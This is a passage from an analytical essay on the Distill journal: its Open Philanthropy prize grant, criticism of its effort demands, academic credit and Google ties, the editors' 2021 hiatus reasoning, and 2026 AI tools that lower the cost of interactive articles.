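Open Philanthropy made its grant under its programme on risks from advanced AI. It explained the decision in *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, which Distill's staff reviewed before publication. Open Philanthropy hoped the prize would encourage a culture of deeply understanding how machine learning systems work, which might make undesirable side effects less likely. It also wanted to meet researchers who could think and write clearly about these systems, and expected that they might also be more open to thinking about the risks of advanced AI.

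The funder with the most explicit interest in AI safety was paying mainly for a research culture and for contacts. It also believed that clear explanations could make machine learning more interpretable over time, but added that this "was not a major consideration". Much of Distill's later output was nonetheless about what happens inside neural networks.

Open Philanthropy also estimated what would happen if it gave nothing. It saw a 60% chance that somebody would run the prize just as well, a 30% chance that the prize would go ahead but be run less well, and a 10% chance that it would not go ahead at all. So it expected that its money would probably make no difference to the quality of the prize. The grant could still be a reasonable bet. Suppose that a well-run prize is worth $v$ and a poorly run one is worth a fraction $q$ of that. If the grant guarantees a well-run prize, it adds on average

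$$0.3(1-q)v + 0.1v .$$

With $q = 0.5$, an illustrative figure, this is a quarter of the prize's value in return for a fifth of the endowment. Open Philanthropy also agreed to handle the logistics, which it thought would be a significant help in itself.

Distill had aimed to choose the first winners of its prize by the end of February 2018. By June, The Scholarly Kitchen could find no announcement. In August the editors admitted that they had not yet awarded the prize. They had received 59 submissions, several of them lecture series many hours long, which they had not expected and had no good way to judge. They also blamed their own perfectionism. They set a new target of Thanksgiving, 22 November.

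Nobody seems to have won the prize. The editors name no winner in their long 2021 post about the hiatus, and Distill's overview page, which now describes the journal in the past tense, still advertises the $10,000 prizes. Open Philanthropy had thought the prize 90% likely to go ahead even without its money. The prize received the money and administrative help, and drew 59 submissions.

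## How researchers and publishers responded

A post about Distill's launch was the fifth most popular of March 2017 on the Reddit forum r/MachineLearning, according to KDnuggets' *Top /r/MachineLearning Posts, March*. Nielsen's announcement also started a long discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

Many commenters were enthusiastic, but threads like these don't measure opinion in the field, because anyone can join in and many people on Hacker News were web developers and designers. The objections are more useful, and Distill's editors later agreed with some of them.

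### Time and web skills

The objection that held up best was that the articles took too much effort to make. A junior faculty member in machine learning admired them but didn't know web development and couldn't see spending the time to make one. The same person would actively discourage students from trying, unless a student was unusually good at web tools and keen to use them. Another commenter listed what an author would have to learn, including version control, web design and several JavaScript libraries, which would take time away from research.

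Distill replied that its editors would help authors for the time being. Later it hoped to match machine learning researchers with data visualization specialists who wanted to enter the field, and eventually to offer grants so that research groups could have their own distiller. Several people with visualization skills volunteered in the thread.

Someone else argued that a Distill article was a good use of time compared with other publications, because researchers have already mostly digested the ideas and only have to write them down. That may be true of an author who has just spent months on a topic. But Distill told authors that an article often took more than 100 hours, and advised them to have at least one collaborator who was very enthusiastic about explaining things.

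In *Distill and 'fairness' in AI research* (2017), Mullenbach, a newcomer to the field, describes a parallel argument on Twitter that Delip Rao had started. One worry was that companies can hire people just to explain and visualize research more easily than universities can. Better tools would only partly close this gap, because even if writing web articles became as routine as using LaTeX, the typesetting system that most researchers in the field use, somebody would still have to spend time thinking of analogies.

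The Twitter critics also worried that a good explanation could "steal" citations from the original paper. A student might learn about the Neural Turing Machine from Olah and Carter's article and cite that instead of the paper that introduced it. Mullenbach liked *Research Debt* but doubted that it would calm these critics. The worry was speculative two days after the launch, but academic credit depends heavily on citations, so the founders' plan could give explainers some credit at the expense of the people who had the ideas.

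### Credit and scope

Commenters on Hacker News disagreed about whether universities would count work published in Distill. One pointed out that a new journal has no impact factor, a measure based on how often other papers cite a journal's articles from the previous two years. Researchers with exciting results want to publish in a journal that already has a high impact factor, so new journals struggle to attract the papers that would give them one.

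The same commenter thought that Web of Science, a commercial citation index, was an even bigger obstacle. European universities used it to evaluate researchers, so articles in a journal it didn't cover would do nothing for an author's funding or promotion. The commenter suggested relying at first on researchers in industry, who depend less on such scores. Distill's early authors did come mostly from industry, though this may not have been planned, and the journal later looked as if it belonged to Google as a result. By 2019 a different index, Ei Compendex, which covers engineering, included Distill.

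Others were more hopeful. One commenter said that many computer science hiring committees unofficially make their first cut by looking candidates up in Google Scholar, so a listing there might be enough. Another, who sat on such committees, promised to argue for this kind of work if it was good.

Olah reported 80 outreach conversations in the previous three weeks, mostly with academic researchers, and said the response had been extremely positive. Supporters included faculty at Stanford, Berkeley, Toronto and Montreal. This shows that the founders had asked many of the right people, but it is weaker evidence of what those people would do on a hiring committee, because it is easy to be encouraging about a new project.

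Some people were also confused about what Distill was for. The announcement described a journal that would replace the PDF, but an article on how to use t-SNE looked more like a tutorial. One commenter thought Distill should be an add-on to existing journals, with a place for code, supplementary material and discussion after publication.

Distill accepted new results, explanations of old ones, essays, and even datasets and tools, but only if the journal was their primary place of publication. The editors didn't want people to see an article as the blog post that accompanies an arXiv paper, because they thought this would defeat the purpose of making such work legitimate. But the broad scope had a drawback for authors, because a committee that saw "Distill" on a CV would have to read the article to tell whether the candidate had discovered something or explained it.

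### Preservation

Some commenters doubted that a journal built on GitHub would last as long as one from an established publisher. Distill's team replied that the journal didn't depend on GitHub, and that keeping the site online would be very cheap even if the journal shut down.

David Rosenthal, who had helped to create LOCKSS, tested whether Distill's interactive articles could be archived. In *Distill: Is This What Journals Should Look Like?*, Rosenthal (2017) suggested loading the t-SNE article and then switching off the laptop's WiFi. The examples keep working because the browser has already downloaded all the code that runs them, so an archive can capture the whole article if its software is set up properly. The Internet Archive's first copy worked only in part, but the archiving tool Webrecorder made a fully working one. The attention, checkerboard and handwriting articles and Goh's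 article on momentum also passed the WiFi test.

Rosenthal concluded that the articles could in principle be preserved as well as PDFs, but only because they were small enough to run in a browser. Machine learning often needs far more computing power and data than that. An article that relied on a data centre would stop working when somebody stopped paying for it, and a paper on self-driving cars couldn't run in a browser. The reviews and reader discussions were also at risk, since GitHub isn't an archive.

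### Independence from Google

Distill charged neither authors nor readers, but its editing and design help were obviously expensive. Rosenthal presumed that Google and Y Combinator paid some of the cost, and warned that this could raise questions about editorial independence.

In June 2018 Kent Anderson made this the main complaint of his article in The Scholarly Kitchen. Hype was at most a side issue in the article, although some later summaries say he called the launch overhyped. Anderson objected that the journal had no legal entity, that Google owned its domain, and that its editors worked at Google Brain. He counted ten articles with 26 authors, of whom 21 worked for Google and 12 had been editors of the journal.

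Anderson's 26 must be authorships, meaning each name on each article, rather than separate people, because he reached his 12 editors by counting Olah six times, Carter five times and Arvind Satyanarayan once. The bylines in ML Anthology's *Distill 2016*, *Distill 2017* and *Distill 2018* give 28 authorships by 15 people for the ten articles published by then.

| What to count | Total | Editors' share |
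|---|---|---|
| Authorships | 28 | 12 (43%) |
| People | 15 | 3 (20%) |
| Articles with at least one editor as an author | 10 | 7 (70%) |

Anderson's "nearly 50%" is a little high as a share of authorships and far too high as a share of people. But the last row supports him more strongly than his own figure. Only three articles had no editor among their authors: the one on t-SNE, Goh's on momentum, and Awni Hannun's on a method for training networks on sequences such as speech. Satyanarayan became an editor two months after his article appeared. Excluding him lowers the editors' authorships to 11, but the number of articles with an editor among their authors is still seven.

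The Google figure is harder to check, since the bylines don't list employers and some cases are debatable. Vincent Dumoulin, for instance, worked on *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* while interning at Google Brain.

A reader commented that IBM and Bell Labs had also published house journals. Anderson replied that those journals carried the company's name, and that Distill should too if it was Google's. He suspected, without direct evidence, that Google avoided this for legal reasons, because a publisher is liable for its content in ways that an online platform isn't. The editors and an adviser hadn't answered his emails, which didn't help their case, but a small volunteer project may never have got round to setting up a legal entity.

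The best evidence on whether Distill's decisions were fair is how it handled its editors' own work. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan et al., 2018) combined several techniques for seeing what an image-recognition network detects and how this affects its answer. Three of the seven authors were or became editors. Justin Gilmer served as acting editor, and the article links to reviews by three outside reviewers, one of them anonymous.

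This is a real safeguard, and it was in place before Anderson wrote. But Gilmer belonged to the same circle. The article cites a paper he wrote with Wattenberg and Viégas, Carter's co-authors on TensorFlow Playground, and acknowledges Wattenberg's detailed feedback. In a field this small, a qualified editor without such ties might have been hard to find. Anderson wanted Distill to separate from Google and add an editorial board and a layer of management. A board from outside Google would have helped, but it would also have made more work for the volunteers who ran the journal.

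Anderson had set out what Distill must do to be taken seriously. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, replied that people already took it seriously and that scholarly publishing needed to adapt instead. He also dismissed The Scholarly Kitchen as largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies. Downes himself described Distill as something Google publishes, which was Anderson's point, and neither of his arguments answers the complaint about conflicts of interest, since a company journal can be both excellent and biased.

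In 2018, Anderson noted that Distill had published only one article so far that year and thought the editors might have lost their enthusiasm. But going by its issue list, the journal became more active, at least for a while, publishing in three months of 2018, six of 2019 and ten of 2020.

### The editors' verdict in 2021

In July 2021, the editors of Distill announced the hiatus, initially for one year. They also explained why they had given up their founding theory that a journal would lead to more articles by giving authors credit.

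They still valued explanations and interactive articles, but they now thought that more liberal institutions take good work seriously wherever it appears, while conservative ones ignore unconventional work even when a journal publishes it. If they were right, Distill made little difference to how either kind of institution treated such work. The committee member on Hacker News who promised to argue for unconventional work fits the liberal description, and the universities that relied on Web of Science fit the conservative one.

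They also concluded that the main bottleneck was the effort an article takes and the rare combination of scientific and design skills it requires. The junior faculty member had said much the same in 2017.

This is the founders' judgment. The statement includes no survey of hiring committees and no data on the authors' later careers. The editors had seen the submissions, talked to the authors, and had every reason to want the theory to be true, so their verdict deserves some weight. But they had less contact with researchers who never considered submitting, the people better credit was supposed to attract. Four years is also a short time for a new journal to change how universities make decisions. A larger journal, with paid staff and a place in Web of Science, might have done better with the conservative institutions.

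The evidence about effort is firmer, because the editors did much of the work themselves. Their mentoring on some early articles took more than 50 hours, about as long as writing a short article of their own. In effect, these volunteers took on part of the work that a good explanation would otherwise require from authors.

Editors' help often came too late, after the author had settled the article's basic structure. Sometimes an editor contributed so much that the authors offered co-authorship. This would have been fair, but an editor who accepted could no longer judge the article independently and would add to the number of articles by editors, which critics complained about.

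The editors defended publishing their own articles in Distill. They said that few people enjoyed making this kind of work, so it was natural that some of them ran the journal, and that Distill had invited some of its authors to become editors. Still, the criticism led them to hold back several editors' articles that they thought readers would have valued. They argued that if publishing useful work in a journal makes it look corrupt, the journal structure may be at fault. That is a good reason to publish such articles elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the suspicion was unreasonable, since readers who trust a journal's peer review are entitled to ask who chose the reviewers.

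For most articles, the editors now recommended self-publication, on separate websites or on a hypothetical "Distill Arxiv". Olah had started a journal partly to give authors a neutral venue, and a website devoted to one article also provides one. The editors also thought informal review was often quicker and more useful than formal review, since authors have a strong incentive to organize it and reviewers want to help somebody they know. This works well for people with knowledgeable friends, but the editors acknowledged that junior researchers may have nobody to ask for feedback except a journal. They doubted that journals were a good way to provide it, but had no replacement ready.

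The editors considered handing Distill over but decided to preserve it as it was. They stopped partly because Distill might be discouraging people from starting similar projects. Nearly four years later, Oderinwale wrote that the journal still had no successor. The most likely reason is the one the editors gave, that each article needed a subject specialist, a visualization expert and a web developer, or one person who could do all three jobs.

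### AI tools and the cost of an article

AI can now do much of the web developer's job. In February 2026, the programmer Simon Willison used a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to build an animation of how a word cloud places its words. It shows the program trying a position for each word, checking for overlaps, and moving the word outward in a spiral until it fits. Willison said watching it made the algorithm clear to him.

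*Design Reflections on Transition to LLM-Aided Novel Visualizations* (Brath, 2026) provides some evidence of how much time this saves. It reviews 55 experimental visualizations made over twelve and a half years, the most recent with the help of language models. Exploring a design took hours instead of days, even allowing for the models' mistakes. One idea, for tables that bend, had gone ten years without a satisfactory version. These are one experienced designer's impressions rather than timed comparisons, and a project could still take many weekends. Brath also found that the models tend to produce bland, conventional designs unless the designer gives specific directions.

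Tang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *ViviDoc*, tried to automate the whole process. They say that making an article like Distill's by hand still often takes days or weeks. In their system, one AI agent plans the document, and the author can edit the plan before another agent writes the text and code. For each diagram, the plan specifies what the reader can change and what they should notice. For example, a diagram about circles has a slider for the radius, and the reader should see that the circumference divided by the diameter stays at about 3.14.

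Twelve people tried the system and rated it 5.0 out of 5 for ease of use and 4.58 for satisfaction with the results. Tang and colleagues also scored the documents on whether the interactions worked, how efficiently the system produced them, how rich the content was, and how good the interactions were. None of these scores measures what a reader learned. The topics came from 101 existing interactive documents, including some from Distill, so someone had already found a good way to explain each one. A new research result is harder to explain because the author has to work out what the reader should notice.

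The junior faculty member's objection is therefore much weaker than it was in 2017, at least regarding web skills. Mullenbach's point about the time it takes to think of a good analogy has held up better. Easier programming also affects the argument in *Research Debt*, which favoured ideas with a large audience. If an agent can build an animation on request, it can be worth making for a single reader, without a journal to publish it.
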